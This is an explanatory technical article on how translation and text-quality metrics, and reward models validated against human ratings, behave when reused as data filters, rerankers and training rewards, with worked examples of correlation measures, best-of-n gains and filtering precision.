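# Using evaluation metrics validated against human ratings as data filters, rerankers and training rewards

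## How metrics are validated and what they are then used for

Automatic evaluators are programs that score the quality of text or images from generative models. They exist because human judgement is slow and expensive. A team that changes its translation system every week, for example, cannot have professional translators read thousands of sentences after each change. The makers of an evaluator usually justify it by showing that its scores agree with human ratings on a sample of outputs. For a long time, developers used the scores mainly to compare systems. They now also use them to discard poor training data, to pick one output from several candidates, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Nobody designed the check against human ratings for these newer uses, and how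 far it carries over to them is an empirical question.

### Evaluators and the ratings behind them

The oldest evaluators are metrics, most of them made for a particular task such as translation or summarisation. BLEU (2002) counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. Newer metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Quality estimation (QE) metrics compare a translation with its source text instead of a reference.

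A reward model is a model that scores outputs to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, often for every kind of request a chatbot receives. Its developers typically show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit the model so that the difference between its two scores r(a) and r(b) predicts the choice:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. These kinds of evaluator overlap. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 evaluators, from word-overlap counts to large language models given only a prompt, on the same translations.

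The human ratings take far more labour. A widely used scheme for translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark errors and a formula turns them into a penalty. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how MQM works at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a metrics contest since 2008. For two of the three language pairs, 18 professional translators read the segments (sentences or short passages) in the context of their documents. They highlighted every error and gave it a category and severity. A major error adds 5 points to the penalty, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to pick out single errors counts as a "non-translation" and adds 25.

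Under MQM, a segment with one mistranslated phrase (5), one clumsy wording (1) and one misplaced comma (0.1) scores 6.1, and a system's score is the average over its segments. From English into German, GPT-4 averaged 1.58 and Llama3-70B 3.62, a difference of about two minor errors per segment. By convention, five clumsy phrases count as much as one serious mistranslation, so a metric that agrees closely with MQM also reflects that weighting. Only one translator annotated each segment, so some of the disagreement between metric and human ratings reflects that translator's taste.

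Much of the annotation has since moved to cheaper schemes. For 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, annotators marked error spans without categorizing them, then gave a score on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". WMT (2026) moved to a contrastive version of this scheme, in which annotators see three models' outputs at once. For reward models, the human data are usually preferences between pairs of answers.

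### Measures of agreement

Suppose an annotator and a metric have both scored four translations of one sentence. The annotator's scores are MQM penalties with the sign flipped, so higher is better in both columns.

| Translation | Errors | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minor | −1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 minor | −2 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 major, 1 minor | −6 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 major, 2 minor | −7 | 0.4 |

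Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. It uses each translation's distance from the average human score (3, 2, −2, −3) and from the average metric score (0.1, 0.2, 0, −0.3). Multiplying each pair of distances and adding the products gives 1.6. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(26 × 0.14) ≈ 1.91, gives a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect line and 0 no linear relation. Because the calculation uses the full size of each distance, one very bad translation can dominate the result.

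Kendall's correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Four translations make six pairs. The human and metric scores give the same order for five pairs and opposite orders for A and B, so Kendall's value is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human scores, here 5/6 or 83%. Without ties, either value can be calculated from the other.

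Ranking accuracy, the usual figure for reward models, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred output receives the highest score. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred and rejected answers scores of 2.1 and 0.4 on one prompt, −0.3 and 0.9 on a second, and 1.5 and 1.2 on a third. Its accuracy is two out of three. The third prompt counts as much as the first, even though the gap between the scores is much smaller. Some benchmarks compare one preferred answer with several rejected ones. If A were the preferred answer in the table above, the metric would fail such a comparison and get no credit for scoring A above both C and D.

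All of these measures apply at two levels. At the system level, researchers average the scores of each system's outputs and check whether the metric and the human ratings rank the systems in the same order. At the segment level, they compare scores for individual outputs. A metric can be right at the system level and often wrong at the segment level. For example, if human raters give system X's translations of three sentences penalties of 0, 5 and 1, and system Y's penalties of 1, 6 and 2, X is better on every sentence. A metric that gives X 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, and Y 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75, correctly ranks X higher on average, by 0.73 to 0.70, but wrongly scores Y higher on the second and third sentences.

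For the 2024 contest, Freitag and colleagues replaced Pearson correlation with forms of pairwise accuracy at both the system and segment levels, because people mostly use metrics to make comparisons. The system-level version gives a metric partial credit when its statistical confidence that one system beats another is close to the confidence in the human data. The segment-level version treats very small metric differences as ties. A year later, using the same measures, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at telling systems apart, while three older reference-based metrics not trained on human ratings (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) led on segments. The organisers called the segment result surprising and did not settle on an explanation.

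### Filtering, reranking and reward

Filtering is the simplest of the later uses. A developer scores millions of sentence pairs from the web with a QE metric, discards those below a fixed threshold and trains on the rest. In the table, a threshold of 0.75 would keep A and B and drop C and D, the two translations with major errors. Because each pair is judged against the threshold and not against other translations of the same sentence, a score of 0.75 has to represent much the same quality for a legal clause as for a line of film dialogue.

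Reranking happens when a finished model is in use. In best-of-n, the model samples n outputs for one input and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Translation researchers call this QE reranking when the score comes from a QE metric. The choice depends only on which candidate scores highest, so scoring all legal clauses too high makes no difference, since the candidates all translate the same clause. In the table, reranking selects B, whereas the annotator would have chosen A, even though filtering on the same scores made no mistake.

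Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also chooses among candidate outputs. It usually uses a reference-based metric, but a new input has no reference, so it compares each candidate with all the others as if they were references. It then selects the candidate with the highest average similarity. If candidates 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, 1 and 3 of 0.7, and 2 and 3 of 0.3, the averages are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.50, and MBR selects candidate 1. The method favours the output nearest to the consensus of the model's own samples. It also requires a lot of computation, since a hundred candidates need 9,900 comparisons if the metric is not symmetric.

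Using the score as a reward changes the model itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer and the evaluator scores it. A second network, the value model, predicts the score, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. Training makes the words of that answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To limit the size of each step, PPO gives no additional gain for pushing the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one further outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. Most developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting version.

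Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, and the advantage of each answer i comes from the scores r of the group alone:

advantage of i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For the four translations in the table, the metric gives advantages of 0.53 for A, 1.07 for B, 0 for C and −1.60 for D. The human scores would give 1.18, 0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Training on the metric would reinforce B most and neither encourage nor discourage C, whereas training on the human scores would reinforce A most and discourage C. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, two answers with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 receive advantages of −1 and +1. Two answers with scores of 0.10 and 0.90 receive the same advantages, so differences too small to be meaningful can affect training as much as large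 ones.

Preference optimisation uses less of the score, because its standard objective depends only on which of two outputs scored higher, not on the size of the gap. The developer samples several outputs, ranks them with the metric and keeps the best and the worst as a pair, here B and D. Training then raises the probability of B relative to D, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

A reward determines which way the model is updated and, in PPO and GRPO, how strongly. Those two methods also score new outputs after every update, and these come from a model already trained toward high scores. The human ratings used to validate the metric were of outputs from other, earlier models.

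### Two literatures

Training on a metric predates the reward models of today's chatbots. Gehrmann's October 2025 position paper, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts the history. Developers trained language models to predict the next word of human text but judged them by metrics. In the mid-2010s, researchers tried to close that gap by using word-overlap scores such as BLEU as rewards for translation, captioning and summarisation. The models began to produce disfluent text that scored well, a problem that metrics sensitive to meaning reduced. Researchers then regularly went on to use new metrics as rewards. BLEURT, for example, came out in 2020, the WMT contest tested it against human ratings, and another group tried it as a reward in 2021.

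Reward models developed separately from evaluation metrics, through work on games and robots in 2017 and a 2020 summarisation study that made PPO popular for text. Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation and contained no evaluation of its reward model.

To measure how far apart the fields had grown, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for signal words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of the citations were from one field to the other, while reward-model papers cited other reward-model papers almost 40% of the time. The true share of cross-field citations may be somewhat higher, because the search misses evaluation papers that use none of the signal words. But the venues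 of the cited papers also suggest a divide, since reward-model papers mostly cite work from machine-learning conferences and cite little from language-processing conferences, where much of the work on metrics appears.

Two small experiments in the same paper suggest that the separation has drawbacks. The first used the hard translation items from a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher. Nobody had previously run CometKiwi, a small QE metric from 2022 (550 million parameters), as a baseline. It was more accurate than GPT-4o on translations from English, at 86% against 80% into Chinese and 68% against 61% into German. It was clearly less accurate on translations into English, at 59% against 77% from Chinese and 59% against 71% from German. The second experiment tested how well models judge whether an article supports its summary. A metric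 trained for this task correlated with human judgements at 0.59, against 0.50 for the best prompted language model.

### Validity belongs to a use

Researchers in educational testing faced the problem of reused scores long before machine learning researchers did. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued in 1995 that validity is a property of what people infer from a score and do with it, and that a simple correlation between the test and some criterion cannot establish it. He meant this to apply beyond exams, and his examples of scores include ratings of artistic products. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, concluded that evidence that a score means what its makers say does not by itself justify any particular use of it, because justifying a use also requires evaluating its consequences. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological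 Testing*, published by AERA, APA and NCME, adopts this principle and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". On this view, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course is not evidence that it can be used to grade their teachers.

Translation researchers have begun to build such tests. WMT (2026) added a task in which an evaluator must label each translation as error-free or not, and named data filtering as one application. The older score-prediction task still ranks evaluators by their correlation with human scores, but entrants now also supply a threshold so that their scores can be tested as yes-or-no labels.

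Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, went further and derived a measure from one specific use. They compare two systems by combining a few human ratings, which correct the metric's bias, with many metric scores, which reduce the noise. For each pair of systems, their measure takes the difference between the two systems' scores on every segment, correlates the human differences with the metric differences, and squares the result. It then averages these squares over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer human-rated segments give the same precision, provided that unrated segments far outnumber rated ones. Because squaring removes the sign, a metric whose differences have a correlation of −0.6 with the human ones would still save about 36% of the annotation, even though it would tend to pick the worse translation if used to choose between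 the two systems' translations of a sentence.

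## What a correlation with human ratings predicts

In one idealised case, a developer can predict how much a metric will help almost entirely from its correlation with human ratings. Suppose a model samples several translations of one sentence, and their quality and metric scores are jointly normal. Quality and scores then each follow a bell curve, and average quality rises linearly with the score. The gain from best-of-n can be derived from this in three steps.

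1. Express each score as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average score for that sentence.
2. Under joint normality, outputs with a given z are better than average by ρ × σ × z. Here ρ is the within-source correlation, meaning the correlation between quality and score among outputs for the same input, and σ is the standard deviation of quality among those outputs.
3. Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest z. On average, this z equals the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, E(n).

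Putting E(n) in place of z gives the formula:

expected gain = ρ × σ × E(n)

E(n) is 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. Moving from four samples to sixteen quadruples the sampling compute and raises the gain by 72%. If the translations of a sentence have a standard deviation of 3 penalty points under MQM, and ρ is 0.4, best-of-4 should lower the penalty by 0.4 × 3 × 1.03 ≈ 1.2 points, slightly more than the penalty for one minor error. If a model produces almost the same translation every time, σ is small, and choosing among its outputs can't improve quality much, whatever the metric.

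Noise in the human ratings does not bias this prediction if the noise is unrelated to the metric. An inconsistent annotator lowers the measured correlation but increases the measured spread of quality by the same factor, so their product stays the same. A developer can therefore multiply the two numbers without correcting for annotator noise, as long as both come from the same ratings. The correlation alone would understate how well the metric tracks quality.

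The same reasoning applies to filtering. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the highest-scoring tenth of a corpus raises its average quality by 1.755 × the correlation × the standard deviation of quality. But because a filter compares outputs for different inputs, the relevant correlation is the pooled one, computed over all inputs together, and the standard deviation is measured across the whole corpus.

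### Two metrics with opposite strengths

The pooled and within-source correlations can differ so much that the better metric for one use is worthless for another. Suppose that quality across a corpus has a variance of 1, with 0.8 coming from the difficulty of the input and 0.2 from differences among outputs for the same input. The first component exists because every system translates some sentences well and others badly. Metric A measures only the first component and metric B only the second, each perfectly.

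A metric that measures one component perfectly has a pooled correlation equal to the square root of that component's share of the variance. This gives √0.8 ≈ 0.894 for A and √0.2 ≈ 0.447 for B. Within one source, B's correlation is 1. A's scores do not vary within a source, so its correlation counts as 0.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Within-source correlation | 0 | 1 |
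| Gain from keeping the top 10% of a corpus | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Gain from best-of-4 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Gain from best-of-16 | 0 | 0.79 |

Anyone choosing by pooled correlation would pick A. A is twice as good a filter as B, although it achieves this by keeping easy sentences. Reranking with A is no better than picking at random, because A gives every candidate for an input the same score.

A provides no signal as a GRPO reward. Every output in a group has the group's mean score, so every advantage is zero. A slightly noisy version of A would be worse, because GRPO would turn small random differences in score into advantages as large as those from B. A would not work well with PPO either, because the value model could learn to predict A's score from the prompt alone, leaving advantages close to zero.

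Real metrics have some of both abilities, and their pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation across inputs and the correlation within them. If 80% of the variance in both quality and the metric's scores is between inputs, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A metric with a correlation of 0.9 across inputs and 0.3 within them then has a pooled correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Raising the within-input correlation to 0.6 would double the gain from best-of-n but raise the pooled correlation only to 0.84.

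### Difficulty and quality in real ratings

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues built real counterparts of metric A, which they called sentinel metrics. They trained models on past human ratings but withheld information needed to judge translations soundly. The source sentinel's only input is the sentence to be translated, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. If a measure ranks this sentinel highly, the ranking reflects something other than the ability to tell translations of the same sentence apart.

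*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports pooled Pearson correlations for 26 metrics on the English–German data from the 2024 WMT contest. The source sentinel came 13th with 0.262, ahead of CometKiwi (0.229), BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149), all of which take the translation as input. The sentinel's correlation among translations of the same source was zero.

The sentinel's success shows that difficulty is a real and predictable part of human scores. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) used models to predict a text's expected translation quality from the source alone, in order to build harder test sets. Models made for this purpose outperformed word rarity, syntactic complexity and an LLM judge. Such predictions are useful for choosing test sentences, but they can't help choose between translations of the same sentence because they don't take the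 translation into account.

A developer who wants the within-source figure can usually get it from data already collected. *Ties Matter* (2023) defines three ways to group the scores when N systems have each translated M sentences:

- **No grouping:** one correlation over all N × M pairs of human and metric scores, which is the pooled correlation.
- **Group by item:** a correlation over the N translations of each sentence, averaged over the M sentences, which is a within-source correlation.
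- **Group by system:** a correlation over the M translations from each system, averaged over the N systems.

Metric A would score 0.89 with no grouping or with grouping by system, and 0 with grouping by item.

Ordinary metrics also change rank when the grouping changes. In Dilanni and Deutsch's data, the QE version of the metric MetaMetrics ranked 5th by pooled correlation (0.357) but 19th when they averaged the correlations computed for each sentence (0.221). PrismRefMedium, a reference-based metric, rose from 23rd (0.146) to 10th (0.307).

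Averaging by sentence also has a weakness, because every sentence counts equally. Suppose all but one of a sentence's translations are perfect and the other has a misplaced comma. The correlation for that sentence depends entirely on the comma, yet it counts as much as the correlation for a sentence whose translations range from perfect to unusable. Dilanni and Deutsch therefore proposed pairwise difference Pearson. They take the difference in human score and in metric score for every pair of translations of the same sentence, then compute a single correlation over the differences from all sentences, so sentences with large differences count for more. By this measure, MetaMetrics-QE is back ahead of PrismRefMedium, at 0.321 to 0.222.

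According to the gain formula, the average gain from best-of-n over many inputs depends on the average of ρ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a sentence's human scores. Averaging the correlations by sentence ignores σ. Pairwise difference Pearson takes it into account, but also penalises a metric for unwarranted differences between sentences in how spread out its scores are, even though these don't affect which candidate scores highest. Multiplying each sentence's correlation by σ before averaging avoids both problems.

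The choice of measure also affects which kinds of error count most. Dilanni and Deutsch constructed artificial metrics that each detected one MQM error category perfectly, and compared how two within-source measures ranked them. Pairwise accuracy with ties tended to rank a metric higher if its category had many errors (a rank correlation of 0.66 with error count, against 0.30 with average severity). Pairwise difference Pearson depended more on severity (0.74, against 0.40 for count), so it is the better guide if one serious mistranslation matters more than several awkward phrases, although a single extreme score can distort it.

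### Choosing among good translations

Bad translations can also inflate a correlation, as differences in difficulty do. They are easy to recognise, so a metric looks more discriminating on a sample that contains many of them than it will be on the output of a strong model. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) removed these two effects in turn. They computed Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw scores, on English–German data from 2023, first for all translations pooled, then among translations of the same source, and finally among only those without a major error.

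| Metric | Pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

xCOMET-XL, a larger relative of COMET, has the highest pooled correlation of all the metrics tested, but is no better than COMET or GEMBA-MQM at comparing translations of the same text. Among good translations, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, does best. BLEU improves when the comparison is within source, perhaps because its designers meant it for comparing translations of the same text. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the neural metrics lose ground because most of them learned to predict the score of one translation at a time, and never had to choose between two translations of the same source.

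Some of the fall in the last column would occur even if the metric were equally precise everywhere. If quality and the metric's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71 and best-of-4 selection raises quality by 0.73 on average. If the candidates come from a better model and the spread of quality halves while the metric's error stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.45. The gain drops to 0.23, because both the correlation ρ and the spread of quality σ have fallen. Human scores for translations without major errors also fall in a narrow range, and the resulting ties lower the correlation further.

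This situation is increasingly common. In the human-rated data that Agrawal and colleagues examined, 19% to 63% of translations had no marked errors, depending on the language pair and year.

### Outlier systems

At the system level, a single bad system can produce a high correlation. Suppose four systems have human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and metric scores of 2, 4, 1 and 3. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system that scores −10 on both raises it to 0.96, although the metric is still useless for comparing the first four.

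*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found the same effect in the 2019 WMT contest, where two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest. Removing those two lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.92 to −0.01 for the QE metric YiSi-2, from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU, and from 0.99 to 0.92 for the stronger YiSi-1. The outliers had hidden most of the difference between good and mediocre metrics.

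Mathur and colleagues identified outliers using the median human score, because an extreme system distorts the mean and standard deviation. They divided each system's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and removed any system for which the result exceeded 2.5.

Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a very high score, and its correlation rose from −0.77 to 0.13 without that system. This error would matter a great deal to someone using the metric to filter out bad translations. Reporting both correlations makes sense because the one with outliers indicates whether the metric can detect very bad output, while the one without them indicates whether it can separate competitive systems.

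A further problem is that few systems take part in each contest. For German–English, the correlation between BLEU and the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that such figures mostly reflect chance, and that they could not tell from the data whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

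They also examined how well metrics show whether one system is better than another, which is the decision researchers actually make. When two systems had a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, human raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the cases. Even when the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Checking one metric against another is a weak safeguard, since all four of the other metrics shared over half of each metric's wrong decisions.

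### Soft pairwise accuracy

Results like these led WMT to adopt system-level pairwise accuracy in 2021, which limits an outlier system's effect to the pairs that include it. But pairwise accuracy penalises a metric just as much for reversing two nearly equal systems as for reversing two very different ones. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit. WMT adopted it in 2024.

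The calculation begins with a permutation test for each pair of systems, X and Y. For every sentence, the test randomly decides whether to swap the two systems' scores, then computes the difference between the averages. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real lead of X over Y. A value near 0 means strong evidence that X is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that Y is better, and 0.5 means that the test cannot separate them. The test runs once on the human scores and once on the metric scores, and the credit for the pair is:

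credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. Four hypothetical pairs illustrate how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| p from human scores | p from metric scores | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

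The metric loses credit in the second row because it ranks the right system first but with only weak evidence of a difference, and in the third because its scores give strong evidence of a difference that the raters could hardly see. In the last row, the metric and the raters rank the systems in opposite orders, but neither set of scores gives good evidence of a difference, so the penalty is small.

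The finer scale makes metrics easier to tell apart. On English–German data from 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, and five metrics shared the same value. Thompson and colleagues obtained 21 different values with soft pairwise accuracy, and the number of statistically significant differences between metrics rose from 108 to 163 out of a possible 210. Gao and colleagues regard the measure as a heuristic because it is based on p-values, which are neither sizes of differences nor calibrated probabilities.

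A high correlation is also weak evidence that a metric can judge single outputs, because averaging over many outputs removes noise. Suppose system X is better than system Y by 0.1 points per sentence, and the metric's estimate of the difference on any one sentence has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On a single sentence, the metric scores X higher 54% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, the error shrinks to about 0.03, and the metric scores X higher 99.9% of the time. The metric would therefore compare the two systems reliably but be nearly useless for choosing between their translations of a given sentence.

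### The best metric for saving annotation

Even when a metric only measures systems and never selects or trains anything, the best choice depends on how people will use the scores. Soft pairwise accuracy suits a team that will rely on the metric alone. The measure that Gao and colleagues derived suits a team that will combine it with a small number of human ratings. Such a team estimates the difference between two systems as follows:

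estimate = D(human, rated) + λ × [D(metric, unrated) − D(metric, rated)]

Each D is the average difference between the two systems' scores on a set of segments, and λ is a weight chosen to minimise the noise. The expression in brackets corrects for chance differences between the rated and unrated segments. If the rated segments happen to favour X more than the unrated ones do, the metric's scores can reflect this, and the estimate moves back towards Y. A constant bias in the metric appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels.

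Suppose that X is better than Y by 1 point on average, and that a metric captures exactly how that difference varies from segment to segment but adds 2 points to every translation by Y. Used alone on a large test set, the metric ranks Y above X with high statistical confidence, so it scores close to zero under soft pairwise accuracy. Combined with a few human ratings, it is ideal, because its score differences between X and Y have a correlation of 1 with the human ones, which makes almost all of the annotation unnecessary. It would also be harmless for best-of-n among samples from X alone, since none of them gets the extra points, but it would wrongly favor Y's translations if the candidates came from both systems.

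Relying on metric scores alone can be misleading. In experiments on six WMT datasets, Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between translation systems using only scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a large language model. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. When the same scores were combined with human ratings, close to 95% of the intervals contained it, and they were still narrower than intervals computed from human ratings alone. Even adding BLEU scores to the human ratings narrowed the intervals somewhat, though adding scores from MetricX, a neural metric, narrowed them much more.

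Ranking metrics by how much annotation they saved gave a substantially different order from ranking them by system-level measures, including soft pairwise accuracy. The order was closer to those from segment-level measures, and closest to the one from pairwise difference Pearson. Annotation saved and pairwise difference Pearson both depend on whether a metric tracks differences between translations of the same segment, so both are related to what best-of-n selection requires. However, annotation saved ignores the sign of the correlation.

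### Assumptions that break in use

The gain formula uses a correlation measured on past outputs to predict the quality of new ones, but that correlation may not hold for them. Mathur and colleagues note that BLEU stayed mostly unchanged for years while its correlation with human scores for English–German shifted in every contest from 2006 to 2016. One likely reason is that the early contests included strong rule-based systems, which BLEU underrated. In best-of-n, the candidates are all samples from one model, whereas the human ratings used for validation usually compare different systems. Training on the score moves the outputs further from the validation data with every update.

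Selection also relies on the highest scores, where there is the least evidence. The highest-scoring of 100 samples is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and in a validation set of 1,000 normally distributed scores, only about six are that high. The correlation depends mostly on the other 994, so it cannot establish that quality keeps rising linearly with the score at the top of the range.

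A metric that only separates the better half of outputs from the worse half can correlate strongly with quality but produce smaller gains than the formula predicts. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.80, higher than any in the table from Agrawal and colleagues. The formula predicts a gain of 0.82 from best-of-4 and 1.41 from best-of-16. The actual gains are 0.70 and 0.80, and more samples cannot raise the gain above 0.80, because the metric gives every output in the better half the same score. If a metric occasionally gives a bad output a very high score, choosing from more samples can lower quality.

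Finally, the formula predicts a gain in human ratings, which may not be what the developer wants. One of the sentinel metrics takes only the translation as input, so it cannot check the meaning against the source. In the 2024 data, its average correlation within each sentence was still 0.298, higher than CometKiwi's 0.244. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it mainly detects fluency and style problems. A developer who reranked with it could expect better ratings according to the formula, but would have no protection against fluent mistranslations.

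A good correlation with human ratings does not guarantee a good correlation with the real goal. If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the goal, the metric's correlation with the goal can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. The value depends on how the part of the metric that is unrelated to the ratings correlates with the goal. In data filtering, the goal is the quality of the model trained on the selected examples, which annotators don't rate when they score a sentence pair.

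## Choosing and testing a metric for filtering training data

A filter can fail in two ways. The metric's scores may not match human ratings of the examples, or they may match while the examples people rate highly are not the best training data. Human labels on a sample of the data are enough to detect the first problem, but detecting the second requires training a model on the filtered data.

### A metric and a threshold as a classifier

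A filter either keeps or discards each example, so a metric with a threshold acts as a classifier. *Beyond Correlation* (Perrella et al., October 2024) tested metrics in this role and, separately, as rerankers. It counted a translation as good if its MQM score was −4 or better, which allows up to four minor errors but no major ones, and as perfect if the score was −1 or better, which allows one minor error.

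Precision is the share of accepted translations that really are good, and recall is the share of good translations that the filter accepts. An F-score combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Perrella and colleagues used a version that favours precision. That suits a developer with plenty of data, who can replace a good example lost by mistake more easily than undo the effect of a bad one. If precision has twice the weight of recall, for instance, the formula is:

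F = 3 / (2/precision + 1/recall)

On the Chinese–English data from the 2023 WMT contest, the best F-score of any metric was 81.6 out of 100 for identifying good translations and 68.5 for perfect ones. Perfect translations are harder to identify partly because there are fewer of them, and partly because the metric has to detect minor errors. The metrics tested date from 2023, but WMT's newer error-free labelling task tests current ones in a similar way.

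A filter's F-score on one dataset is a poor guide to its F-score on another, because precision depends on the share of good examples in the pool. Suppose a filter accepts 85% of good examples (its recall) and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones (its false-positive rate). If 700 of 1,000 examples are good, it keeps 595 good examples and 90 bad ones, so its precision is 0.87. If only 200 of the 1,000 are good, it keeps 170 good examples and 240 bad ones, and its precision falls to 0.41.

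| | 70% of the pool is good | 20% of the pool is good |
|---|---|---|
| Examples kept, out of 1,000 | 685 | 410 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| F-score of the filter | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| F-score from keeping everything | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The metric separates good examples from bad equally well in both columns. To reach a precision of 0.87 in the poorer pool with the same recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 30% to about 3%. The last row is useful for checking published results, because a filter that rejects nothing already gets a high F-score when most examples are good. The filter's 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it looks. In the poorer pool, its 0.50 is a large improvement on keeping everything, although more than half of the examples it keeps are bad.

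The best threshold also varies between datasets. For one metric in Perrella and colleagues' test, it was −3.57 on one year's data and −5.45 on another's. A developer who applied the −3.57 threshold to the second year's data would discard every example scoring between the two values, although keeping them gives a higher F-score. Some of this difference would occur even if the metric behaved identically in both years. When good examples are common, loosening the threshold reduces precision only slightly, so the threshold with the highest F-score is lower.

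Many developers avoid the problem by keeping a fixed share of the pool, such as the top-scoring half, but the base rate still limits the result. If 20% of the pool is good, at most 40% of the top half can be good, even with a perfect metric. If 70% is good, keeping half discards at least two in every seven good examples.

### Quality filtering of translation data

WMT's human labels cover the output of translation systems. Sentence pairs from the web also have other faults, such as a sentence paired with the wrong translation or with no translation. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, tested how much QE metrics help with such data. They halved each of the large training corpora that WMT supplies, which the organisers had already cleaned, cutting the English and German corpus from 293 million sentence pairs to 146 million.

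They compared four ways of choosing the half to keep. One was random selection. Another was Bicleaner AI, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence is a translation of the other, with little regard to how good the translation is. The remaining two were QE metrics: CometKiwi, and a QE version of BLEURT that they trained themselves and called BleurtQE. On each half, and on the full corpus, they trained a translation model from scratch. These are the models' COMET scores on the 2023 WMT test set:

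| Training data | English–German | English–Japanese | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 81.8 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Random half | 80.8 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| Bicleaner AI half | 82.2 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| CometKiwi half | 82.9 | 83.7 | 82.5 |
| BleurtQE half | 83.5 | 84.0 | 82.2 |

Models trained on the half of the data selected by either QE metric scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher than models trained on the full corpus. The gains were smaller on technical talks, a domain further from most of the training data, and some language directions had no gain there.

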